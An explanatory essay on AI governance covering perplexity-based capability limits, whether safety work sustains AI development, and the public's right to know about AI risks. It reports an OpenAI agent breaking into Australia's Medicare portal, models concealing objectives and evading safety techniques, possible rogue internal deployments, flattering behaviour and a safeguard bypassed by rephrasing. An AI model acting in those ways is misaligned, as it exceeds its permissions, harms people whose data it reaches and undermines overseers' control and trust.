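Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that Altman and Brockman's proposal does not specify where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obey it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. Downes (2026), in *People must remain in control of the future*, a short commentary on their essay, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. That is harsh, since a limit that moves only after a company proves its safeguards work would still be a limit. But if companies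 judge their own safeguards, they could raise the limit whenever it became inconvenient.

OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which it calls its "closest approximation of model IQ". In pretraining, the first and broadest stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token, or fragment of text. Perplexity measures how uncertain the model is about what comes next. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on up to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the tokens that actually followed, then:

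loss = −(ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that always gives the correct token a probability of 1/4 has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing blindly among four options. If that probability rises to 1/2, perplexity falls to 2. Lower perplexity is better, so a limit on ability would keep it from falling below a certain level.

A company can use the loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. The loss also captures improvements in efficiency, which a limit on computing power would miss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes two METR employees who welcomed OpenAI's decision to publish its scores. One of them called perplexity a natural measure to set limits on. OpenAI gave up some secrecy by publishing the scores, because they help competitors see how far along it is.

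### Kaplan's objections

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He praised Pachocki's article, published Anthropic's own loss figures and offered to work on shared measures. But he saw three drawbacks to basing a limit on loss. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提议给AI设"限速牌"，Anthropic回应* (2026) describes them in detail.

One problem with a limit on pretraining loss is that the loss doesn't reflect what a model learns later, when companies use reinforcement learning to teach it to solve problems, write code and behave as an assistant. Kaplan compared four OpenAI models on Anthropic's internal score for overall ability. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3, but scored 137 to o3's 149. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable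 o3.

Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's own scores show little difference in pretraining between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. A limit set just beyond GPT-4 in 2023 might have allowed most of the progress that followed.

Kaplan also thinks companies could easily cheat by changing how they train a model so that its loss looks worse but the model is no less capable. Ivanov gives an extreme example in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. A model that never writes the letter Z gives every Z a probability of zero, so its perplexity is infinite on any text that contains one, however capable it is otherwise. An inspector would notice that trick, but perhaps not a subtler one. Even when nobody cheats, models are difficult to compare because companies divide text into tokens differently and train on different data.

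Kaplan still worries that a limit on pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic trains its models on thousands of artificial tasks, called reinforcement learning environments, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. A badly chosen limit could therefore make AI more dangerous while appearing to slow it down.

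To estimate how much progress would continue under a limit, Ivanov compared 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index rose by 6.9 points a year, compared with 13.3 points for the best open-weight models overall. The first rate is 52% of the second, with a plausible range of 35% to 75%. If the same holds for the leading companies' closed models, which Ivanov is not sure of, freezing perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. It would probably slow progress less than that, because companies would move staff and computing power to work the limit still allowed.

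Halving the speed would still delay dangerous capabilities far more than Anthropic's six weeks, so Kaplan's objections are reasons to add other measures rather than to abandon limits. He suggests also tracking the overall ability of finished models, their skill at evading monitoring and how much AI speeds up AI research. These are closer to what people fear, but a company can fully test a finished model only after all its training, when the model it may have to hold back already exists. It can measure loss earlier, as soon as pretraining ends.

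## Does safety work sustain AI development?

Most people who sign warnings about AI don't want to end its development. *Pacing the Frontier* says that society may need to buy time "to realize AI's potential". Some companies and governments go further and claim that safety work allows development to continue. Other dangerous industries offer some support for this claim, since their accidents were very expensive and aviation grew enormously while becoming much safer. Getting anyone to pay for safety work is the harder problem, because a company bears the whole cost of its own work but shares the benefit with its competitors.

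### Two meanings of "sustainable"

People who call AI development sustainable may mean only that no disaster or public backlash will stop it. At the United Nations, "sustainable" usually refers to the 17 Sustainable Development Goals that member states adopted in 2015, which include ending poverty and hunger. AI is sustainable in this sense if it helps achieve those goals.

*Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (2024) was the UN General Assembly's first resolution on AI. Member states recognised that safe AI could speed up progress towards all 17 Sustainable Development Goals, and that badly or maliciously designed AI could hinder it. They wanted safety standards "to promote, not hinder, digital transformation", but also called on governments to stop using systems that pose undue risks to human rights. The resolution covers only non-military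 AI and does not mention extinction.

The UN General Assembly adopted the resolution without a vote on 21 March 2024. According to *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* (2024), more than 120 countries co-sponsored it. Fifty-five countries submitted the draft, and China joined them before the adoption. In August 2025 the Assembly agreed to set up a scientific panel on AI and a regular dialogue between governments, neither of which can impose safety rules on a company.

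The AI industry could avoid every disaster, and so be sustainable in one sense, but fail to be sustainable in the other because it leaves poor countries further behind. This could happen, for example, if only rich countries could afford its products. Executives who argue that safety keeps development going mostly mean that it helps avoid disasters and backlash.

### Safety and development in China

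Chinese officials routinely present safety and development as complementary. China's rules on generative AI, in force since August 2023, commit the state to giving equal weight to development and *anquan*, a word that means both safety and security. At Davos in January 2025, Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared safety to a car's brakes, saying that a driver who can't control them can't accelerate with confidence.

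In 2024, Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed that AI's safety and ability should improve together. He calls this the "AI-45° law", after the 45-degree line on a graph of one against the other. Zhou accepts that safety may fall behind, but only for short periods. He also thinks that putting safety far ahead of ability would hold back useful technology.

The line is more a metaphor than a measurement, because safety and ability have no common unit. OpenAI and Anthropic don't even agree on how to measure ability. The word *anquan* also covers political control, and the 2023 rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values". A company could therefore improve its *anquan* by censoring its chatbot more, without making the model less likely to break out of a test.

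### The argument step by step

The case that safety work sustains development has three premises:

1. Serious failures cost more than preventing them would.
2. Safety work prevents some of those failures.
3. Those who pay for safety work gain enough to keep paying.

Older industries provide evidence for testing the first two. The third depends on each company's incentives, and it can fail even when safety work would clearly benefit the whole industry.

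### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down after a valve stuck open and operators, misreading the situation, cut back the emergency cooling water. A similar valve had stuck at a plant in Ohio 18 months earlier. An engineer at the company that made both reactors had urged it to send operators clearer instructions, but it had not. Preventing the accident might have taken little more than a letter and some training.

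*Three Mile Island* (1980), a report by the US Congress's audit agency, GAO, estimated that decontaminating and repairing the plant would cost $500–600 million. The owners also came close to a financial crisis because they had to buy expensive electricity from elsewhere. The cleanup alone eventually cost about $1 billion.

Other companies paid heavily too. *Three Mile Island-2* (1982), an engineering paper, estimates that safety modifications cost about $50 million per nuclear plant. The US had roughly 70 working reactors, so the total would have been around $3.5 billion, about six times GAO's estimate for the damaged plant. Regulators also delayed licences for finished plants.

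Safety work did help the nuclear plants that remained. The industry founded an institute in 1979 to inspect plants and share lessons among them. US reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 90% by the early 2000s, partly because they had fewer unplanned shutdowns. Better management and faster refuelling also contributed.

After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, US regulators did not approve construction of another new reactor until 2012. The accident was only one reason, since utilities had already been cancelling orders as construction costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Some critics also blame safety rules for making new plants too expensive. The nuclear record supports the claim that preventing accidents costs less than having them, but it also shows that an industry can become safer and still stop growing.

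### Commercial aviation

Aviation is a strong example of safety and growth going together. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated that one passenger died for every 350,000 boardings worldwide in 1968–77, compared with one for every 13.7 million in 2018–22. Airlines carried about 4.5 billion passengers in 2019. At the 1968–77 rate, nearly 13,000 of them would have died that year, or about 35 a day, and so many people probably wouldn't have flown.

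Regulators require much of this safety work, so a careful airline doesn't have to worry that a careless one will undercut it. Companies also share information about near misses. In 1998 US regulators and the industry set out to cut the risk of death by 80% in ten years, and they reported a fall of 83%.

Boeing's 737 MAX shows what can happen when a company has a financial reason to avoid a precaution. Two crashed in 2018 and 2019, killing 346 people, after software repeatedly pushed their noses down because of faulty readings from a single sensor. Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if its pilots needed simulator training, which gave Boeing a reason to play down the changes from older models.

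The crashes and the grounding that followed cost Boeing about $20 billion. Losing $1 million on each of the roughly 5,000 MAX aircraft on order would have cost $5 billion. Before the crashes, however, Boeing would have been comparing that certain cost with an uncertain one. On money alone, spending $5 billion to avoid a $20 billion disaster makes sense only if the disaster is at least 25% likely. Using a second sensor would have been far cheaper and easier to justify.

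### Cruise's robotaxi accident

On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then misclassified the accident as a side-impact collision and dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over, according to the NZ Herald. She survived with severe injuries.

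Cruise's fines were small. Fortune (2024) reported a $1.5 million federal penalty for failing to report the crash fully, and Dallas Innovates' *GM Scraps Its Cruise Robotaxi Service After Resuming Dallas Testing* reported a $500,000 criminal fine for submitting a false report. The company reportedly settled with the pedestrian for $8–12 million.

The interruption to Cruise's business cost far more. California suspended the company's licence, and Cruise recalled all 950 of its cars. Within weeks, according to Fortune (January 2024), its chief executive resigned, and the company fired nine other executives and cut almost a quarter of its staff. Before the crash, GM had expected Cruise to bring in $1 billion a year by 2025, according to Fortune (2023). GM stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

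The accident can't fully explain Cruise's closure. WBHM's *GM to retreat from robotaxis* reports that Cruise had more than $10 billion in operating losses since 2016 on revenue of under $500 million. GM's stated reasons for closing it included growing competition and the cost of expanding. Better software might have prevented the dragging, but honest reporting would have cost almost nothing and might have kept regulators' trust.

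Waymo, Cruise's main competitor, kept operating in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and had plans for three more cities when GM gave up on Cruise, Fortune reported in December 2024. By spring 2025 Waymo was providing more than 250,000 paid rides a week. Three Mile Island set back the whole nuclear industry, but after Cruise's accident Waymo, which had been careful, could take the customers.

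### The lawsuits against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more state attorneys general followed in October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The states allege that OpenAI falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, and that the chatbot encouraged delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. OpenAI also faces more than a dozen private lawsuits over alleged harms. The company says it has industry-leading protections for young users. In November, the Los Angeles Times reported that California had also sued, over the Hugging Face break-in.

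These cases are too recent to show what failures will cost an AI company, but they do show that a company can face legal costs long before anything close to a catastrophe happens. OpenAI's monitoring took more than a week to raise an alarm about the break-in, and a faster alarm would probably have limited the damage.

Safety work is less certain to prevent failures in future models. According to Nolan, Anthropic told investors that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by concealing their objectives, and that its ability to measure their alignment might decline. Unlike an aircraft part, a model may behave differently when it is being inspected.

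### Who pays?

Suppose four AI firms would each lose 100 if an accident led the government to shut down the industry, and the chance of this is 10%. One firm could do safety work that costs 10 and cuts the chance to 5%. (The numbers are invented.)

| | The firm that does the work | The other three firms | Whole industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in expected losses | 5 | 15 | 20 |
| Cost of the work | 10 | 0 | 10 |
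| Net result | −5 | +15 | +10 |

Each firm's expected loss falls from 10% of 100 to 5% of 100, so each gains 5. The industry gains 20 for a cost of 10, but the firm that pays gains only 5, so it won't do the safety work unless rules or customers reward it.

If customers valued the safety work enough to bring the firm an extra 6 in profit, its total benefit would be 11, more than the cost of 10, and it would go ahead. The four firms could also split the cost, each paying 2.5 for a benefit of 5, although each would prefer to let the other three pay. Liability could also justify the work. If the accident would be this firm's fault and a court would make it cover everyone's losses, it would have 400 at stake instead of 100, and the work would be worth 20 to it. But if the firm had only 150 to lose before going bankrupt, the work would be worth just 7.5, less than it costs.

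Rules have to be well designed too. If a regulator made all four firms spend 10 each, they would spend 40 in total. The industry's expected loss was only 40 (a 10% chance of losing 400), so the firms could at best break even, and only if the work removed all the risk. The rule might still be worthwhile for everyone else. If the accident would also cost the public 1,000, removing the 10% risk would save the public an expected 100.

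The assumption that an accident at one AI company would hurt the others is plausible. Ortutay quotes Anthropic's warning to investors about a serious safety incident "involving any frontier AI", even one its own models did not cause. In June 2026 the US government restricted Anthropic's Fable model after Amazon researchers had reportedly got information about software vulnerabilities out of it just by rephrasing a question. Fortune (2026) suggested that OpenAI might now hesitate to release its next model for fear of losing billions to a similar order. OpenAI then had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. But Cruise's accident shows that a competitor can escape the damage, or even benefit.

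Companies may also be spending less on safety than would be good for them. thezvi thinks that AI labs "massively" underinvest in alignment and safety, and that shifting resources to them would be "selfishly good" for each lab because it would increase sales. If he is right, better judgement from managers would be enough to get some safety work done without outside reward.

Anthropic's legal form could also help. It is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against the interests of other people and the company's stated public purpose, according to the cover of its S-1 filing. In the example, a firm that cared about its three competitors' losses a third as much as its own would value the work at 5 + 15/3 = 10, and would break even. Anthropic's founders were due to hold 50.1% of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders could not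 easily overrule them. But the directors still decide how much weight to give each interest.

### The race to the top

Anthropic's answer to the problem of who pays for safety work is a "race to the top", in which one company's safer practices push rivals to match them. Amodei says this means showing that a careful practice is possible, then using market pressure to spread it. He stresses that it does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI.

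Amodei's main example is recruitment. When people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He writes that once a few have done so, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. In the four-firm example, safety work would pay for itself if it attracted engineers worth an extra 6 to the firm. But Amodei gives no names or numbers, and a competitor can become interested in a practice without adopting it.

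The best-documented case is Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023, which required stronger safeguards once a model passed certain levels of dangerous ability. In a review of the policy, Anthropic (2026) says that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and that some companies built filters like Anthropic's to block bioweapons requests. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, count 11 other companies with such frameworks and note that lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union drew on them.

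This does not prove that Anthropic caused the change. The blog post *Two Anthropics* points out that pressure from regulators could also have led companies to adopt similar frameworks. The British government asked leading AI companies to publish their safety policies before its November 2023 summit. At the Seoul summit in May 2024, 16 companies promised to publish frameworks before the next one, in Paris. Meta published its framework in February 2025, days before the Paris summit and 17 months after Anthropic's. That timing fits the governments' deadline much better than it fits competition with Anthropic.

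A delay of 17 months is also very long in AI. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, argued in April 2025 that nobody should rely on a race to the top, and that governments need to "lift up the floor" with minimum safety practices. His point holds even if the race works for most companies, because one careless company could cause an accident that shuts them all down.

Customers can also push companies to weaken safeguards. Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026) reports that Anthropic was trying to relax some of the safeguards on its Mythos and Fable models because customers complained about how often the models refused requests. Some of those refusals were probably unnecessary, so relaxing the safeguards might do little harm. In another case, customer pressure led to a better outcome. Anthropic had required business customers to let it store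 their data for safety monitoring, then introduced a way to monitor without storing it. OpenAI had recently previewed a very similar system.

Governments may not reward caution either, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon showed.

### The end of Anthropic's promise to pause

The original Responsible Scaling Policy implied that Anthropic would pause development if it could not keep the risks acceptable. In February 2026 the company dropped that commitment. It argued that if it paused while others continued, less careful companies would take the lead and it would lose its ability to do safety research.

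The four-firm problem recurs here. Anthropic says it could put its current safeguards in place alone and at reasonable cost, but that the strongest ones might be impossible without collective action. It cites the research organisation RAND's view that protection against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will probably require help from the national security community. A race to the top can spread safeguards that cost a company little more than they bring in, but it is much less likely to spread those that could make a company lose its place in the market.

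Williams and Freund at first worried most about the loss of the pause promise, but they thought the change was better than keeping a promise that Anthropic would not follow. The old policy had an escape clause if competitors lacked similar protections. It also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a dangerous level, because doing so would have triggered expensive requirements. They now worry that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises, which would be the reverse of a race to the top, where companies copy each other's improvements.

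They also liked that Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective ones if the cost was similar. Anthropic later delayed a training run on its own, so giving up the formal promise did not end all voluntary restraint.

Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute, an independent research group, said Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety" it had used for marketing. She has long thought the company pays too much attention to possible catastrophes and too little to the harm its chatbots can do now.

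The race to the top also depends on Anthropic staying near the front. Amodei accepts both that a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards and that "being ahead also accelerates the field." He believes Anthropic's record justifies the strategy overall. Checking this would require comparing the safety practices Anthropic spread with how much it sped up AI development, and no such comparison exists.

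### When safety work makes a better product

Some safety methods also make AI more capable and easier to sell. One is training on human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to produce the kind those people prefer. Researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, published an influential version in 2017, partly to make AI follow goals that are hard to write down.

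In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a small model trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to those of GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. Researchers had developed RLHF partly for safety, and later that year OpenAI used it to build ChatGPT, the product that set off the current AI race.

If safety work also makes models more profitable, it is easier to explain why companies pay for it, but this weakens the claim that the work makes development safer. Suppose a method cuts the chance of a disaster from 10% to 5% for each generation of models, but also makes the models so profitable that companies build two generations in the time one would have taken. The chance of at least one disaster in that time is then 1 − 0.95 × 0.95, or 9.75%, almost the same as the original 10%.

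Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, has defended it by arguing that companies would soon have found something similar, and that researchers needed to get simple methods working before they could study harder problems. He is probably right that the idea was too useful to stay undiscovered for long, but it is much harder to say whether a year or two without it would have mattered.

Methods that please customers can also make a model less safe. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made the model flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company had given users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings more influence over training, and people tend to reward agreement. Filters against bioweapons requests, by contrast, protect the public but do little for most customers and occasionally block harmless questions. Without rules, companies have a reason to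 favour safety work that attracts customers, whether or not it prevents the worst accidents.

### People who don't want development to continue

The sustainability argument won't persuade anyone who thinks AI development should stop. *Pacing the Frontier* uses the phrase "to realize AI's potential", which Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute called "bullshit". He pointed out that AI also has the potential to wipe out humanity, which he thinks is much easier to achieve than a benefit such as curing ageing. In his view, the phrase makes AI sound like a good thing that needs a little extra care, when the signers should have treated it like an explosive. thezvi found this criticism too harsh but would have preferred "potential upside".

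If Soares is right, safety work that prevents small accidents could even do harm by keeping the industry growing until a large one happens. The Three Mile Island accident caused no immediate deaths but still forced every American nuclear plant to change. Some people hope that a similarly limited AI accident would lead governments to act. But such an accident might not stay small, and it would hurt people who had not agreed to be harmed for the sake of a warning.

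Some people who want a halt want it to be temporary. Lifland wants an immediate pause, but if China were determined to race regardless, he would want the United States to resume development as slowly as it could without losing. He mainly wants to prevent the most dangerous systems from being built until researchers know with high confidence how to build them safely, which he thinks will take more than a year or two.

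Amodei rejects a halt, partly because he believes companies can build AI safely, but writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. He and Lifland therefore agree that whether development continues should depend on safety. They disagree about how close researchers are to making AI safe, and about how much a company should build before it knows whether they can.

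## Does the public have a right to know about AI risks?

When executives warn about AI, much of their evidence stays inside their companies. The case for a right to know is strong for dangers people could do something about, such as a break-in at a government agency, and weaker for technical details that would mainly help an attacker or a competitor.

### The argument and its premises

The argument has three premises:

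1. AI companies expose people to serious risks that those people never agreed to.
2. The companies have information about these risks that outsiders lack.
3. Without that information, people can't consent to the risks, and voters and lawmakers can't make an informed decision about them.

If all three are true, the people who have the information seem to owe it to the people at risk.

The first premise needs some care, because everyone faces risks they never agreed to. Pedestrians don't consent to each passing car, for example, but legislatures set the rules of the road in public, with good statistics on how many people cars kill. Someone who thinks extinction risk is fanciful might also reject the premise, but that is a poor reason to oppose disclosure, since the companies hold some of the evidence that could settle the matter.

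Good evidence supports the second premise. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes how the evaluator assessed catastrophic risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The assessment required access to the companies' most capable internal models and to private information about their use. METR concluded that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing. Nobody could have established that by using the public versions of ChatGPT or Claude.

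Outsiders guessing what AI companies know can easily be wrong. On 28 November 2026 the mathematician John D. Cook discussed rumours that AI labs were withholding results about encryption. *Cryptography in the Age of AI* (Cook, 2026) gave a reason to suspect that they weren't withholding any breakthroughs. A week later Anthropic and OpenAI announced that they were withholding details of weaknesses they had found.

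The third premise is true but supports the argument less than it seems to. Consent requires information, but even a fully informed person can't opt out of a risk to the whole planet. The argument therefore depends mostly on democratic decision-making. Democracies often let someone examine the evidence on the public's behalf. For example, most people who live near a nuclear reactor have never read its safety analysis and rely on a regulator who has. The premises support letting someone accountable to the public see everything relevant, and telling the public enough to judge whether that person is doing the job properly.

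### What kind of right?

A moral right is a claim that people have whether or not any law recognises it, while a legal right is one that a court or government agency will enforce. In 1980 an American living beside a chemical plant arguably had a moral right to know what was in its tanks, but in most places had no legal right to find out.

Laws can also give people a right to request information or impose a duty to publish it. Freedom of information laws mostly give a right to request, and they mostly apply to public bodies rather than companies. A duty to publish requires an organisation to disclose information even if nobody asks. AI incidents need this kind of duty, because people can't ask about a break-in they haven't heard of.

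Regulators have a much stronger right to demand information from AI companies than ordinary people do. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, demanded records from Anthropic and OpenAI, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that OpenAI promised to "engage constructively". But the FTC acted only after the companies had disclosed a series of incidents, and it generally keeps the records from its investigations confidential.

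### Precedents from pollution law

On 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked toxic gas that killed thousands of people. Local doctors knew little about how to treat the survivors. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. The following August, a leak at a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia sent more than 100 people to hospital. Congress passed the Emergency Planning and Community Right-to-Know Act in 1986.

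The Act requires companies to tell local emergency planners which hazardous chemicals they store, and to notify officials immediately of dangerous releases. Many industrial plants must also report each year how much of each listed chemical they release or send away as waste. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) publishes these figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory. The reporting rules don't limit how much a plant can release.

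Under the Aarhus Convention, a 1998 United Nations treaty, anyone has a right to request environmental information from a public authority without giving a reason, and the authority should normally answer within a month. In an emergency, authorities must immediately publish any information they hold that could help people prevent or limit the harm. They can refuse requests to protect public security or business secrets, but they must interpret these exceptions narrowly. The treaty mostly covers Europe and Central Asia, and the United States has not joined. It binds public authorities, so it would rarely cover information that only a private company holds.

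The European Court of Human Rights considered a similar duty in *Guerra and Others v. Italy* (1998). Forty women who lived about a kilometre from a chemical factory in Manfredonia complained that the authorities had not told them about the danger or what to do in an accident. In 1976 an explosion at the factory had released gas containing arsenic, and 150 people had gone to hospital with arsenic poisoning.

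The Court rejected the residents' freedom of expression claim. It held that the right to receive information stops a government from blocking what other people want to share, but did not oblige Italy to collect and publish information itself. The Court did find that Italy had violated their right to respect for private and family life, because it had never given them the information they needed to judge the risk of continuing to live there.

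The ruling is a useful precedent for a town next to a dangerous factory. Anyone using it against a government over AI would have to link a specific danger to their own home and family, which is harder when the danger affects everyone equally. The ruling also covers the duties of states, so a company would have to disclose something only if the state required it to.

### Did disclosure reduce pollution?

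American plants reported much lower emissions after the Toxics Release Inventory began. Reported releases of the chemicals it had covered from the start fell by almost half between 1988 and 1999, according to the EPA. Some of the pressure came from investors. *Pollution as News* (Hamilton, 1995) found that companies in the inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in share value on the day the first figures came out. *Information As Regulation* (Konar and Cohen, 1997) found that the companies whose shares fell most later cut their emissions more than others in their industry.

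Some of the reported fall in emissions was not real. Many plants have to report a chemical only if they use more than 10,000 pounds of it a year. A plant that cuts its use by only 6%, from 10,500 pounds to 9,900, can stop reporting, and its emissions then seem to drop to zero. *What Do We Really Know?* (Lori Bennear, 2008) estimated that this effect could explain up to 40% of the reported decline in Massachusetts. *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data* (Scott de Marchi and James Hamilton, 2006) compared companies' reports with data from the EPA's air monitors and found that large reported cuts did not always match what the monitors measured.

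Stricter pollution laws also came into force in the 1990s, and it is difficult to separate their effect from that of the inventory. A study of drinking water has a better comparison, because American water suppliers had to produce annual quality reports from the late 1990s, but only the larger ones had to mail them to customers. In *The Impacts of the "Right to Know"*, Lori Bennear and Sheila Olmstead (2008) studied 517 suppliers in Massachusetts and estimated that the mailing rule cut violations among the larger suppliers by 30–44%, and the more serious health violations by 40–57%.

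Disclosure therefore probably changes what companies do, if the figures are comparable and reach people who can react. AI companies would be harder to study this way because there are so few of them and they have nothing as simple to report as pounds of a chemical.

### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into a web portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal one without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. The agent tried and failed to get private data from another agency, then retrieved both public and non-public data from the Medicare portal. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages released in parliament.

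| Date (2026) | What happened | Days since the breach |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal | 0 |
| 12 August | By this date, OpenAI's security team has documented the incident | 54 |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, which runs Medicare | 83 |
| 11 September | Services Australia's security staff see the email | 84 |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and several security bodies have learned of it | 92 |

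OpenAI has a partial excuse for not reporting the breach in the first 54 days, because it hadn't noticed it yet and found it only by going back through billions of agent runs. That excuse doesn't cover the next 29 days. The usual reasons for secrecy don't either, because OpenAI could have told the agency privately without helping an attacker or revealing how it trains its models.

The way OpenAI reported the breach also caused trouble. It emailed a Services Australia address for security tips from the public and described a "security vulnerability". OpenAI had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records, and it offered to brief the agency's staff. But an agency that receives many tips from strangers could easily miss one about a break-in by an AI system. Services Australia took about 36 hours to notice the email, then several more days to confirm the flaw and inform senior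 officials.

Prime Minister Anthony Albanese complained about how long the disclosure took, according to *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’* (Kobie, 2026). *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* (Hollingworth, 2026) reports that he described the hack in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman that he was disappointed. But his own staff were not in a hurry to tell the public. Documents described by Information Age show government staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

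Computer security researchers customarily tell the owner of a vulnerable system first, then publish once the owner has fixed it or had a reasonable time to do so. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for security flaws, normally allows 90 days. OpenAI took almost that long to send its first email, though for most of that time it did not know about the breach. The Australian public eventually learned the details because a senator, Fatima Payman, asked for the documents. Her right to ask was useful only after somebody had revealed the breach.

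### Information hazards

An information hazard is true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term in a 2011 paper. The standard example is a recipe for a dangerous virus, and AI models can now produce new information hazards.

Anthropic and OpenAI announced in a joint statement on 5 December 2026 that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet (Anthropic, 2026). The weaknesses are in the mathematics itself, so they existed before the models found them. The companies told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods or the exact timing of the discoveries.

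The two companies did tell people to move to post-quantum cryptography, a newer kind of encryption that should resist quantum computers. They say the official US standards for it don't share the weaknesses. Both plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027, years ahead of their earlier schedules.

Anthropic and OpenAI did not name the encryption algorithms in which their models found flaws. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) points out that bitcoin owners therefore can't tell whether the mathematics protecting their coins is safe. Naming the algorithms would help them, but it would also show attackers where to look.

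Whether to publish a weakness depends largely on how likely attackers are to find it on their own. In an invented example, the damage is 100 if attackers strike within a year and nobody has prepared.

| | Chance that attackers get the method | Damage if they do | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Say nothing | 20% | 100 | 20 |
| Warn people but withhold the method | 25% | 50 | 12.5 |
| Publish everything | 100% | 40 | 40 |

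A warning is the best choice here. It slightly raises the chance of an attack, because attackers learn there is something to find, but it also gives defenders time. If attackers instead had a 90% chance of finding the method when the companies said nothing, and 95% after a warning, the expected damage would be 90 for silence, 47.5 for a warning and 40 for full publication. Keeping the method secret made sense at 20%, but in this case it would lead to more expected damage than publishing it.

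Shafi Goldwasser, who won the Turing Award for her work on the foundations of cryptography, argues in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (2026) that nobody can assume mathematical discoveries will stay within one country or a few AI labs. This is a reason to think rediscovery is likely. She wants companies to be careful about how they disclose threats to systems in use, especially when defenders need time to respond. But she objects to slowing the research, because cryptography earns trust by surviving attacks.

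Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, which Fortune disclosed with her article. The next day, Anthropic and OpenAI cited her in defence of continuing their research, which they have an obvious interest in defending. Her argument also implies that their secrecy should be temporary. If others will find the same weaknesses, the companies are giving people time to switch, and the case for withholding the methods will weaken as people switch.

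Anthropic has been more open when it saw less danger. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published in July, describes in detail two attacks found with its Claude Mythos Preview model and notes that neither affects any system in use. One of them significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme. The day after publication, Willison (2026) quoted the cryptographer Matthew Green, who thought AI had become good at codebreaking at nearly the best possible time. The world is already replacing its old algorithms, so researchers can test the new ones before everyone depends on them.

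A warning about cryptography that includes clear advice serves most of the purposes of a right to know. The public still has to trust the companies and the government about how urgent the danger is.

### Trade secrets

METR's study of how much AI speeds up research at Anthropic is a harder case. Anthropic gave METR unusually broad access to internal data and let it publish its main conclusions. But according to the redaction note in METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers."

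This reason serves Anthropic's interests, since the company would rather not teach its competitors. It could also reflect a sincere concern about safety. METR was investigating whether AI progress is becoming dangerously fast, and publishing Anthropic's best methods could speed up that progress.

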